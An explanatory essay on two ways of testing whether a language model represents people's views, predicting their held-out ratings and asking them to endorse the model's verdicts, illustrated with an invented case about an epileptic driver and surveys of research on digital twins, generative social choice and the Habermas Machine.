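# Two tests of whether a language model speaks for people: predicting their ratings and asking them to endorse its verdicts

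## What are the two ways to check a verdict made on someone's behalf?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can judge a case on behalf of someone who has never thought about it. A researcher gives the model a record of what the person has said about her values, describes the case and asks what she would want done. The person is a *stakeholder*, someone whose views the decision should reflect. The model's judgment is its *verdict*, and the reasons it gives are the *rationale*. *Extrapolation* is inferring what people would say about this case from what they have said about principles or other cases.

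A researcher can check a verdict made on a stakeholder's behalf by asking her to judge the case on her own and comparing her answer with the verdict, or by showing her the verdict and asking whether it represents her. The two checks can give opposite results for the same person and verdict, even though both seem to test whether the model speaks for her.

The main reason to extrapolate is that people can review only a small fraction of what a model is asked. More than 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT for health information, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a project on how the company's models should behave, about 1,000 people each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts. That is at most about 20,000 reviews, fewer than the roughly 29,000 messages ChatGPT received every second in mid-2025, according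 to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives a second reason to let a model predict people's preferences, which is that when a group drafts a text together, nobody can rate a sentence that hasn't been written yet.

People could state principles instead of judging cases. Anthropic trains its model Claude on a long document it calls a constitution, and says that in novel situations models need "to apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules". But a principle gives rather little guidance until someone applies it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares models with judges, who work out what a rule means by applying it to one case after another, and who sometimes find that several extrapolations fit the earlier cases equally well.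 A model, like a judge, then has to choose one, and its choice may not be the stakeholder's.

### Mara and the driver

Mara is invented. She has written that a chatbot should respect people's privacy unless someone could be badly hurt.

A user tells a health chatbot that he has stopped taking his epilepsy medicine and still drives. The model's verdict, on Mara's behalf, is that the chatbot should urge him to stop driving but alert no one. Its rationale is that a seizure at the wheel is possible but not certain, that the chatbot cannot check who he is or whether his story is true, and that people who expect to be reported to the authorities will stop mentioning their symptoms.

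Mara's sentence could imply that, but it could just as well imply the opposite. The General Medical Council's *Patients' fitness to drive and reporting concerns to the DVLA or DVA* covers British doctors in nearly this position. A doctor should make every reasonable effort to persuade the patient to stop driving. If the patient continues, and the doctor believes this exposes others to a risk of death or serious harm, the doctor should contact the licensing agency promptly. The GMC also warns that patients may avoid seeking help, or play down their symptoms, if they expect doctors to disclose what they hear. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) commits the company to notifying the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", though that rule is about violence. A seizure some time in the next few months is a credible risk, but it is hard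 to say whether it is imminent. Mara's "could be badly hurt" is vaguer than either rule.

### Running the tests on her

In the *prediction test* Mara never sees the verdict. She reads the man's message and then three possible responses in shuffled order:

- urge him to stop driving and alert no one;
- urge him to stop, and alert the licensing agency if he refuses;
- answer his medical question and leave the driving alone.

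The researcher asks Mara which response is best. Her choice is an *independent rating* because she makes it without seeing the model's verdict or rationale. The researcher also keeps it from the model, which makes it a *held-out rating*, and then compares it with the model's verdict. If Mara chose to urge him and alert no one, the model predicted her choice correctly. One match is weak evidence, since a random pick among three responses would match hers a third of the time. The researcher therefore scores the model by its share of matches over many cases and many people.

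Holding back ratings for the test takes some care. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people to rank four chatbot responses to a prompt and rate criteria for a good response from −10 to 10. Participants could also add their own criteria. To test whether the criteria predicted people's preferences, the researchers generated new responses and collected new rankings, because participants had written their criteria after seeing the original responses. Some of the new rankings came from the original participants and the rest from people who had never seen the prompts.

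In the *endorsement test*, Mara reads the man's message, the verdict and usually the rationale. The researcher then asks how well the verdict represents her view, on a scale from "not at all" to "completely". The model succeeds if her answer reaches a level fixed in advance, say "mostly". In the plain version, the researcher doesn't ask what verdict she would have given herself. The wording of the question matters because Mara might think the verdict defensible, or accept it as a company's policy, without seeing it as her own view.

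A researcher who wants both answers from Mara has to collect her independent rating first, because she can't rate independently after seeing the verdict. Even then, she may defend her earlier rating when asked whether she endorses the verdict.

The tests also suit different ideas of the model's job. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, distinguishes a model that stands in *as* a person, which succeeds when it matches what she would say, from a model that acts *for* her, which succeeds when she feels well served. Political theory has a similar, older distinction between the delegate, who votes as the constituents would, and the trustee, who votes as he or she judges best. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, point out that scoring a model against people's expressed preferences treats it as a delegate. A trustee that departed from Mara's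 own answer for an excellent reason would lose a point. An endorsement test could restore the point if Mara came to agree, but it would also reward a bad reason that she liked.

### Four possible results

Suppose Mara takes both tests, starting with the rating. For simplicity, assume she chooses either the model's response or alerting the agency.

| | She endorses the verdict | She rejects the verdict |
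|---|---|---|
| **Her own rating: alert no one** | The model may have understood her, or the case was easy | Right action, wrong reasons; or she does not want a model speaking for her |
| **Her own rating: alert the agency** | Persuasion, better understanding or indifference | The model misjudged her, or her one sentence was too thin to go on |

When the model's verdict matches Mara's and she also endorses it, the result is weaker evidence than it seems that the model speaks for her. If nearly everybody would urge the man to stop and would alert no one, a model that knew nothing about Mara would have done equally well.

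Mara can reject a verdict that matches her own because she objects to the rationale. Perhaps she wants no alert because she does not trust chatbot companies to pass health information to the state. The model also decides against an alert, but its rationale opens with the point that a seizure is not certain, which she finds callous. She would be embarrassed to have those reasons given in her name.

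If she would have alerted the agency and also rejects the verdict, the model fails both tests, but the problem may be her sentence rather than the model. It is unclear whether "could be badly hurt" covers a seizure that may never happen. Giving the model a few of her judgments on similar cases might help more than using a better model.

The remaining case, in which the model fails the prediction test but passes the endorsement test, is awkward to interpret. Mara would have alerted the agency, and the model's verdict was different, but after reading the verdict and its rationale she says that they represent her. (The tests also disagree when the verdict matches her own and she rejects it, but asking her about the rationale will often explain why.) At least three things could explain Mara's endorsement.

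The rationale was fluent and gave only one side, and it may have persuaded her for reasons that had little to do with what she valued beforehand. An equally fluent rationale for alerting the agency might have persuaded her too. Experiments could measure how often that happens.

Or she may have come to a *better understanding* of her own view. Mara has always cared that patients can be frank with those who advise them, but she had not connected this with the driver until she read the rationale. In that case her first answer was a hasty application of her own values, and the prediction test marks the model down for a verdict closer to what she would say on reflection. Fulay and colleagues relate the trustee's role to what Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2004 called "extrapolated volition": the values people would hold if they were better informed, more rational and had longer to deliberate.

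Mara may have been indifferent. She may have picked the alert because the form required a pick, and later endorsed the verdict because it seemed reasonable and objecting takes effort. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses the survey researchers' term *non-attitudes* for answers that people give without holding an opinion. It distinguishes these from *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, and from *genuine preferences*, which tend to stay the same over time and when the question is reworded.

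Constructed preferences make it hard to tell persuasion from understanding, because a rationale changes which considerations stand out. If Mara had no settled view of epileptic drivers and chatbots before she started reading, there was no view for the model to get right or wrong. This is a problem for the prediction test as much as for the endorsement test, because the rating that stands for "what Mara would have said" may be no more stable than the endorsement that contradicts it. Fell makes a similar point about unfamiliar topics, where people's own later answers cannot serve as a stable ground truth.

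If a study runs only the endorsement test, researchers can't tell whether Mara agreed with the verdict all along or changed her mind, because either way the study records a yes. As Fell describes it, agreement can come about because the model moved toward the person, the person moved toward the model, or both. A study that runs only the prediction test counts all mismatches together, whether Mara would happily accept the model's verdict or be outraged by it.

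### What exactly is she endorsing?

So far Mara has endorsed or rejected a verdict. Researchers ask people to endorse other things as well, and the reports tend to use the same words, "agree" and "represent", for all of them. In Mara's case the questions would be:

- *A verdict:* does "urge this man to stop driving, alert no one" represent your judgment of this case?
- *A statement of opinion:* does this paragraph about medical privacy capture your view?
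- *A principle:* should chatbots respect privacy unless someone could be badly hurt?
- *A process:* is it acceptable to settle such rules by surveying 1,000 people and having a model summarise their answers?
- *A representative:* may this model answer, vote or argue on your behalf from now on?

Endorsing one of these does not mean endorsing the rest. Mara may still reject the verdict that a model derives from a principle she wrote herself. Agreement with a principle someone else wrote is even weaker evidence that a person would accept the verdict. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open language model, includes a survey on how far chatbots should follow each article of a Swiss AI charter. A respondent can give the highest rating to both "Preventing Harm" and "Human Agency", but the two articles conflict when the man with epilepsy gets into his car.

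Inferring general principles from people's judgments of particular cases is no safer. In its collective alignment project, OpenAI had people rank responses to particular prompts, and had a model rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec, the company's written rules for model behaviour. Researchers and models then used the disagreements to propose changes to the rules. The company concedes that deciding whether comments on single conversations support a general change is "not an exact science", and that it did not check its final proposals with the participants. The participants had also judged each case in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. Their approval of particular responses therefore did not amount to approval of the new rules.

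A statement of opinion falls between a principle and a verdict. Fish and colleagues judge a statement's value to a person by how accurately and completely it captures her view on a topic. If Mara hasn't thought of a case like the driver's, she could find a paragraph on medical privacy accurate and complete and later discover that it doesn't settle that case.

Accepting a process is different again, because a process is meant to bind even people who dislike the outcome. Mara might think a survey of 1,000 people is a fair way to decide, yet be appalled by the result. She might also like the resulting rule but object to how the company arrived at it. OpenAI itself worries that a procedure with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough.

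Mara has to take the most on trust when she approves an *AI representative*, a model set up to answer, vote or argue for one person. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that copying a person's every utterance is too strong a standard for a representative, because it can phrase things differently without changing any outcome, and also too weak, because small departures can compound over a discussion. They propose testing instead whether the group's decision is worth as much to its members as it would have been if the person had taken part herself. Mara cannot judge that from a few sample answers. If she approves the representative after reading its verdict on the driver and two or three others, she is also approving many future verdicts on cases that neither she nor anyone else has looked at.

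## What does it show when a model predicts people's own ratings?

To run the prediction test on many cases, a researcher shows the model some of each person's ratings and anything else that person has said about their values, then has it predict the remaining ratings.

Researchers can run this kind of test on views about how an AI should behave by using PRISM, a collection of ratings that crowdworkers gave to chatbot responses in late 2023. Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how important eight qualities, such as being factual, were to them in a model. They then had a few conversations with chatbots and rated the responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) uses these data to test whether information about a participant improves predictions of their ratings.

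### Scoring the predictions

Suppose Mara rates the three responses to the driver from 0 to 100, and the model tries to predict her ratings.

| Response | Mara's rating | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Urge him to stop, alert no one | 60 | 70 |
| Urge him to stop, alert the agency if he refuses | 80 | 65 |
| Leave the driving alone | 10 | 30 |

The *mean absolute error* is the average distance between prediction and rating, here 15 points. The share of *exact matches* is zero. This measure suits questions where people pick an option, but it is strict for a 100-point scale. The *correlation* is 0.92, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures whether high predictions go with high ratings. The model puts two of the three pairs of responses in the right order.

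The model picked the wrong response despite a correlation of 0.92. It reversed the only two responses whose order people are likely to disagree about, since hardly anyone would rate ignoring the driving above either of them. If the model will be used to choose a response, the researcher should report how often its first choice matches the person's.

Researchers correlate predicted ratings with actual ones in two ways, and *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports both. The first, used in Mara's case, correlates one person's ratings across many items. It shows whether the model reproduces her pattern of high and low ratings, much of which she probably shares with everyone else. The second correlates many people's ratings of a single item, which shows whether the model can predict who rates it higher or lower than others.

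Models with the same average error can also differ in how well their predictions correlate with people's ratings. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) gives the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while a model that knows much more about them might predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point on average, but only the second correctly predicts which person feels less in control.

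### What would a lazy guess have scored?

*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested *digital twins*, models that use a person's past answers to predict how that person would answer new questions. When the twins were confident, their predictions were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. The paper calls this a high degree of accuracy, but that is hard to judge without a baseline. If most people answered 5 or 6, a program that always guessed 5 would do better. The twins were confident on only about half the questions and left the rest to the human.

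The simplest useful baseline predicts the majority answer for everyone. If the model barely beats it, the questions were easy or the model has learned little about individuals. A second baseline predicts from demographics such as age, gender and party. If it does as well as the full model, then nothing Mara wrote about privacy has improved the predictions.

Random guessing can get a fairly high accuracy score. Peng and colleagues calculate accuracy by dividing the error by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from 1, so a miss by one point on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. Across their studies, random answers scored 0.629.

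### How high could the score go?

People don't always give the same answer twice, so we shouldn't expect a model to match all their answers. Suppose a model matches 68% of people's held-out answers. Two weeks later, the same people answer the same questions again and repeat their first answer 80% of the time. Their self-consistency is 80%, and the model's *normalised score* is 68 divided by 80, or 85%.

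The model gets 68% of people's answers right, and the normalised score of 85% is that figure divided by people's own consistency of 80%. If the majority answer alone matches 60% of answers, a program that always gave it, with no information about individuals, would have a normalised score of 75%. The model would then have covered 8 of the 20 percentage points between that program's 60% and people's own consistency.

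The average may also combine very different results. If 80 of 100 cases were easy and 20 were contested, the model could score 68% by matching 62 of the easy ones and 6 of the contested ones. Picking at random among three responses would do about as well on the contested cases.

Researchers want to divide by the *noise ceiling*, the best score any model could expect given that people's answers vary. The 80% measures self-consistency, which is only a stand-in for that ceiling. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) sets out the arithmetic for questions with two options. If a person gives her usual answer with probability *p* each time, independently, her two answers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If she agrees with herself 80% of the time, this equals 0.2, so *p* is about 0.89. A model that always predicted her usual answer would therefore be right about 89%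 of the time. This is higher than her 80% agreement with herself because only one of the two answers being compared now varies at random.

The same 80% could also arise if 60% of the answers never change and the other 40% are coin flips, half of which happen to match on the retest. Then no model could beat 80%. So the ceiling for two-option questions is somewhere between 80% and 89%, and a single retest can't show where. Measured against 89%, the invented model scores about 77% rather than 85%.

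Correlations have a similar ceiling. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of automated language marking, takes the highest possible correlation with a set of noisy ratings to be the square root of their reliability. Ratings with a reliability of 0.80 would allow a correlation of at most 0.89. Neuroscientists also use noise ceilings for models of brain activity. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, find that the existing estimation methods set the ceiling too low in various settings, which makes normalised scores too high.

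### Interviews and digital twins

The best-known real result is similar to the invented one. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, covering their life stories and their views on current issues. The researchers took the interview script from an existing sociology project so that they could not tailor it to the test. They gave a language model each person's transcript and had it predict that person's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The model matched 69% of participants' answers. Participants matched 81% of their own answers two weeks later, so the model's normalised score was 85% (69 divided by 81). A model given only demographics had a normalised score of 71%.

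In late 2026 Park and colleagues revised and retitled the paper, and repeated the analysis with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The last column below shows each result divided by the participants' self-consistency.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
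| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving the model a person's interview closes half the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching how consistently people repeat their own answers, while demographics add only a point. Listening to individuals does help, but some of the gain comes from finding answers in the transcripts. The researchers removed 27 questions that closely resembled ones in the interview, but the transcripts still state the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and give some basis for inferring it in another four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Inferring such facts is useful, but it is different from extrapolating a person's values to a case she has never considered.

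The same participants also played economic games for real money, choosing for example how much to share with a stranger. Here the interviews didn't help. No version of the prompted model predicted individual choices more closely than the average choice did. (Park, Liang and Bernstein, three of the researchers, have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind. The data collection came first.)

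Peng and colleagues set a harder test using Twin-2K-500, a data set in which about 2,000 Americans had each answered more than 500 questions. Earlier twins built from it had reached an accuracy of 72%, or 88% of what participants achieved on a retest. Peng and colleagues invited the participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation, and had the twins answer the same questions. The twins' accuracy was 0.748 with all 500 answers, 0.746 with demographics alone, and 0.734 with no personal information. Across people, the correlation between the twins' answers and the participants' averaged 0.20 with all 500 answers and 0.15 with demographics alone. The full set of answers therefore helped the model distinguish between people only slightly, and the twins' answers were closer to the generic model's than to those of the people they represented. Newer models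 such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the results overall.

Models have predicted people's answers better when the new questions were similar to ones those people had already answered. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins of 500 people from a large German household survey and held out 183 questions from the same survey. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation across people was 0.59. Park and colleagues' revision also reverses one of Peng's findings. Simulations given interview and survey answers agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. The newer model may explain part of the difference. But the similarity between the old and new questions probably matters too, and most people have never answered a survey question anything like one about a chatbot's duty towards an epileptic driver.

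The twins' mistakes were also biased in one direction. In Peng and colleagues' studies, they accepted algorithmic hiring more readily than their human counterparts did and thought online targeting less of an intrusion on privacy. Anyone using a model to predict what people want from AI should check for this bias, since a company could wrongly conclude that its users mind such practices less than they do.

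A model can predict a group's average answer accurately without predicting its members' individual answers well. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that shuffling the twins' answers at random among the participants would leave the group averages unchanged. In their tests, twins could reproduce average effects while providing little information about which individuals differed from the average.

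### Cases on which people disagree

The Moral Dilemma Dataset shows how much a model's performance can depend on whether people agree with one another. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, the user asks whether it is all right not to pay for a brother's graduate school. The researchers had a model rewrite the posts, because language models tend to favour the narrator and may have memorised the original threads. They then asked each model to judge each dilemma as many times as people had, and compared how often the model and the people judged the behaviour acceptable.

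The models came close to the human share when nearly everyone agreed. The best single models missed it by an average of 25 percentage points over all the dilemmas, and by about 34 points when people were almost evenly split. Pooling several models' judgments reduced the error on those near-even splits only to about 30 points.

Part of the pattern is arithmetic, since a model that always sides with the majority will be 5 points off when 95% of people agree and 50 points off when they split evenly. But the models did behave roughly this way. On the contested dilemmas, even the best ones often kept giving the same judgment when half the readers would have disagreed. The models included GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, which are now well out of date, and newer ones may do better. Russo and colleagues improved alignment by 64% just by prompting models with the values that people tend to mention on each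 topic.

The dataset measures agreement with a crowd, so it can't show whether a model given information about Mara could predict her answer when people split evenly. It does show which cases to test. The majority answer will nearly always be hers too when 95% of people agree, so a model needs information about her only as opinion becomes more evenly split.

### Was there an opinion to predict?

All these scores treat a person's first rating as the right answer, even if it is a non-attitude, a rating with no opinion behind it. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for people who had rated the same exchange more than once. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. This looks more like a constructed preference, since the answer could seem balanced one day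 and evasive the next. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. They had picked these cases for being inconsistent, so the percentages do not apply to ratings in general. In about a fifth of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points.

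This matters more because the errors don't cancel out. In a second data set, where people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, the less consistent raters gave scores 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's judgment on 18.6% of the prompts. A model that perfectly predicted the original majority would have been wrong about the majority of the more consistent raters on those prompts.

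Jenke and King give a good reason to think that people whose answers are unstable may still have opinions. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of respondents changed their answer when asked an identical two-option question moments later, and improving the wording made little difference. In one experiment, they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, and asked them to vote for four offices. About 45% did not vote for A every time. Much of what looks like a lack of opinion could therefore be ordinary randomness around a real preference. This may well be true of Mara and the driver, but I find it hard to extend to the person who rated "Hello".

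Whichever explanation is right, researchers should ask people the same questions more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating some items, even if only a small subset. Researchers can then score the model against each person's usual answer and report separately the cases where a person has no usual answer.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Asking two people the same question again won't reveal that they understand it differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each may be consistent. A model can match both raters on easy cases without having learned what either means by the word.

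Models also seem to give a narrower range of reasons than people do. When Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in rationales, the ten most common made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of the humans'. Autonomy made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the humans'.

A wide enough prediction test will catch a model that predicts people's verdicts from the wrong reasons, because different reasons eventually lead to different verdicts. Suppose again that Mara rejects an alert because she distrusts chatbot companies, while the model predicts her rejection on the basis that a seizure is uncertain. If the researcher changes the case so that the man's own doctor would send the alert, Mara may change her answer when the model predicts that she won't. An ordinary sample will contain few cases like this, so someone has to write them on purpose.

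### Who is the model wrong about?

An overall match of 68% could be an average of 71% for nine-tenths of participants and 41% for the remaining tenth. Peng and colleagues found their twins more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Guessing from group membership can also cause errors. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, asked older models how harmful men and women would find various claims about abortion. A 2023 version of GPT-3.5 exaggerated the gap between the sexes, and GPT-4 understated it.

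Researchers can address some of this by reporting each group's score next to its self-consistency. In Park and colleagues' revision, accuracy differed by 6.9 points between education groups when the model had only demographics, and by 2.7 points when it had interviews and survey answers. The participants' own consistency differed by 3.5 points, so the remaining gap may not come from the model. With the richer information, however, the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. Researchers also can't score a group separately if the study recruited too few of its members.

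### Predicting Mara's answer without asking her

Even if a model predicted Mara's ratings perfectly, that would not mean she had agreed to anything, just as predicting her vote correctly is not the same as her casting it. This matters little when a friend orders for her in a restaurant, because a good guess is enough and she can send the dish back. It matters more when the verdict is about a driver she never hears of, because she has no chance to reject it.

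She may also have rated the three responses as a survey participant, without knowing that her answers would help decide what a chatbot does with real patients. If she had known, she might have taken longer, answered differently or refused to take part. Whether a model that predicts her ratings accurately could ever have the authority to speak for her depends partly on what she has consented to, which the prediction test doesn't measure.

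## How did people rate statements written to represent them?

A system that can predict people's ratings can draft many statements, predict how each person would rate each one, and keep those with the best predicted ratings. Real people then rate the statements it keeps. Researchers have built and tested two systems of this kind. Generative social choice sums up a population's opinions in a handful of statements, and the Habermas Machine writes one statement for a small group to agree on.

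### Five statements about abortion

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tried to summarise American opinion on abortion in five statements, each representing a fifth of the population. They surveyed 100 US residents, chosen to match the population by gender and 2020 election vote. Participants answered four open questions, such as what their opinions were rooted in, and summarised their position in three sentences. They also rated five example statements and explained each rating. The median participant spent 26 minutes writing.

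The researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to predict how a given person would rate a given statement and to write statements that a given group would rate highly.

The process builds the set of five statements, which the researchers call a *slate*, one at a time. It first searches for the statement that a group of 20 of the 100 people would like most, judging each candidate by how much the least satisfied of the 20 would like it. It adds that statement to the slate, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search among the people who remain, until everyone has a statement.

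If the model did both jobs perfectly, the slate would be guaranteed to satisfy what Fish and colleagues call *balanced justified representation*. No group of 20 people would all rate the same alternative statement at some level or higher, say "excellently", while each rating their assigned statement below that level.

To prove this, suppose there were 20 such people. When the process first set one of them aside, all 20 were still available, so it could have chosen their alternative. It would have chosen another statement only if 20 people would all rate that one "excellently" or better too. Whichever statement it chose, the person it set aside was one of 20 who would rate it at least "excellently", so she has no complaint about the statement assigned to her.

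GPT-4o could write a statement for a given group, but it struggled to pick out 20 like-minded people from the full list of participants. The researchers therefore had it score how far each person agreed with 50 points drawn from their answers, and used a standard clustering algorithm to group people with similar scores. GPT-4o then wrote statements for several groups and predicted how everyone would rate them, and the process kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

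### Could GPT-4o predict the ratings?

For the prediction test, the researchers held out one of a person's five ratings and had GPT-4o predict it from everything else that person had written, including the other four ratings. They repeated this for every rating, making 500 predictions. The mean absolute error was 0.93 on a seven-point scale from 0 to 6.

The process depends more on the order of the ratings than on their exact values, so the researchers also compared ratings in pairs. When two ratings differed, GPT-4o correctly predicted which was higher in 86.7% of pairs. A program that always predicted the same number would have scored 50%, because a tied prediction counted as half correct.

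GPT-4o ordered 83.3% of pairs correctly even when both ratings were for the same statement. Knowing only which statements were popular could have been enough to do fairly well overall, but it couldn't help with these pairs, which compare different people. The digital twins in Peng and colleagues' studies did badly on this kind of comparison. GPT-4o probably had an easier task, since it had read each person's own account of the topic the statements were about.

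### What does the 84% mean?

Fish and colleagues then recruited 100 new people and showed them ten statements in random order. Five made up the slate, and the other five were a slate that GPT-4o wrote directly from a single prompt containing all the original answers. For each statement, participants answered "how well does this summary capture your viewpoint on abortion?" on a scale from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6).

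The paper reports that 84 of the 100 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by the slate. However, nobody had told the participants which statement was meant for them. The researchers collected the ratings first, then matched 20 people to each statement so as to maximize the average rating. The matched statements had a mean rating of 5.31, while the mean over all ten statements was 2.74, between "moderately" and "well".

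Matching people to statements after they have rated them can greatly raise the score. Suppose a person has a 30% chance of rating any statement "excellently" or better, and her five ratings are independent. The chance that she rates at least one of the five that highly is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Real ratings aren't independent, and the limit of 20 people per statement keeps some people from being matched with their favourite, so this calculation doesn't estimate how the 84% came about. But it shows that a slate can score over 80% even when each statement on it suits only a minority.

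This is fine for a slate, which only needs to include one statement that fits each person, even if the others don't. Finding a fit shows that the slate covers a good range of views, but not that the model could have predicted which statement would fit a particular person. A model that gives a verdict on Mara's behalf has to predict her view.

The slate from the single prompt did nearly as well:

| | Generative social choice | Single prompt |
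|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" represented | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" represented | 30 | 28 |
| Less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |
| Mean rating of matched statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 | 9 |

Clustering and prediction therefore raised the headline figure from 78% to 84%, a difference of six people. The last row is a rough check of the guarantee. For each slate, the researchers looked for the largest group who would all rate some statement from the *other* slate at a given level while rating their own matched statement lower. A group of 20 would have broken the guarantee. Neither slate had a group close to that size, though a statement outside both slates might have attracted a bigger one.

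The first survey could show how well a slate scores when its author has read nobody's opinions, because GPT-4o wrote the five example statements without seeing any answers. A hundred people rated those statements, and Fish and colleagues have published the responses, so anyone could match those people to the statements in the same way. If that slate also scored close to 78%, the model's general knowledge of American opinion would explain most of the result.

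The survey does have some real strengths as an endorsement test. The new participants had put no work into the slate and saw no separate rationale for it. They were also quite willing to say that a statement did not capture their view, since the median rating was only "moderately". Most Americans had surely thought about abortion before, and a paragraph is unlikely to have changed many minds. The 84% is good evidence that the slate covers the range of American opinion on abortion. It is poor evidence that GPT-4o represented the 100 people whose answers it had read, because they never saw the slate. (The researchers suggest letting participants vote on the final slate when the stakes are high.)

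### Imperfect predictions

The guarantee assumes perfect predictions, and GPT-4o's were off by almost a point on average. A 2025 follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and colleagues), works out what remains of the guarantee when the model makes mistakes. If no prediction is off by more than a set amount, and the model's statements fall short of the best possible ones by a limited amount, the process can no longer rule out a complaint from 20 people who slightly prefer some alternative, but it can still rule out one from a larger group with a stronger preference. Larger errors raise both the group size and the strength of preference required.

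β limits the worst error, though, and the 0.93 in the abortion trial was an average. For those predictions β would have to be at least 0.93, and probably a good deal more, which on a seven-point scale makes for a weak guarantee.

The follow-up also introduces a program called PROSE, which needs no ratings or special survey questions. It takes any collection of texts and a limit on the slate's total length, such as 100 words, and determines how many statements to include. If nine people in ten hold one opinion, statements expressing it should get nine-tenths of the words.

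Boehmer and his co-authors tested PROSE on four data sets, drawn from drug reviews and from a discussion of city improvements on Polis, a platform where people vote on each other's comments. It beat four simpler methods on both user satisfaction and proportionality. But "user satisfaction" seems to mean satisfaction as predicted by a model, because the reviews and comments already existed and the paper's evaluation tools include a prompt for predicting ratings. If so, PROSE produces slates that a model predicts people will like, and people would still need to rate them to test that prediction.

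### How the Habermas Machine works

A slate can include statements that contradict each other. The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, looks instead for one statement that a whole group will endorse. Bakker and colleagues had built a predecessor in 2022 by training a language model to turn a small group's written opinions into a consensus statement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the newer system on British participants, 5,734 in all, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A discussion of one question takes about 15 minutes and goes like this:

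1. Each member of a group of about five writes an opinion in private. The average length is 65 words.
2. A language model drafts 16 group statements from these opinions.
3. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts.
4. The machine treats the predicted rankings as ballots in an election and keeps the winner.
5. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The members rate and rank these, and a real election with the same voting rule picks one.
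6. The members write critiques of that statement. The machine drafts and selects revised statements, the members vote again, and finally they choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The members never talk to each other, and they know that an algorithm writes the statements. They still have to do all the reading and writing. *Habermolt* (2026) tries to remove that burden by having AI representatives deliberate in people's place.

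Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022. The one that predicts rankings is very small by current standards, but the researchers had trained it on earlier participants' rankings, which mattered more than its size. According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the study's supplementary materials, the small model predicted people's rankings significantly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that had only received instructions.

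The explainer also describes one group's discussion of whether voting should be compulsory. The statement that won the group's vote was mainly against it and proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout. The machine had extrapolated this proposal from the opinions of the participants, none of whom had suggested it.

### Better liked than a human mediator's statements

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as its mediator. The mediators were trained to write group statements and received a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and rated their quality higher.

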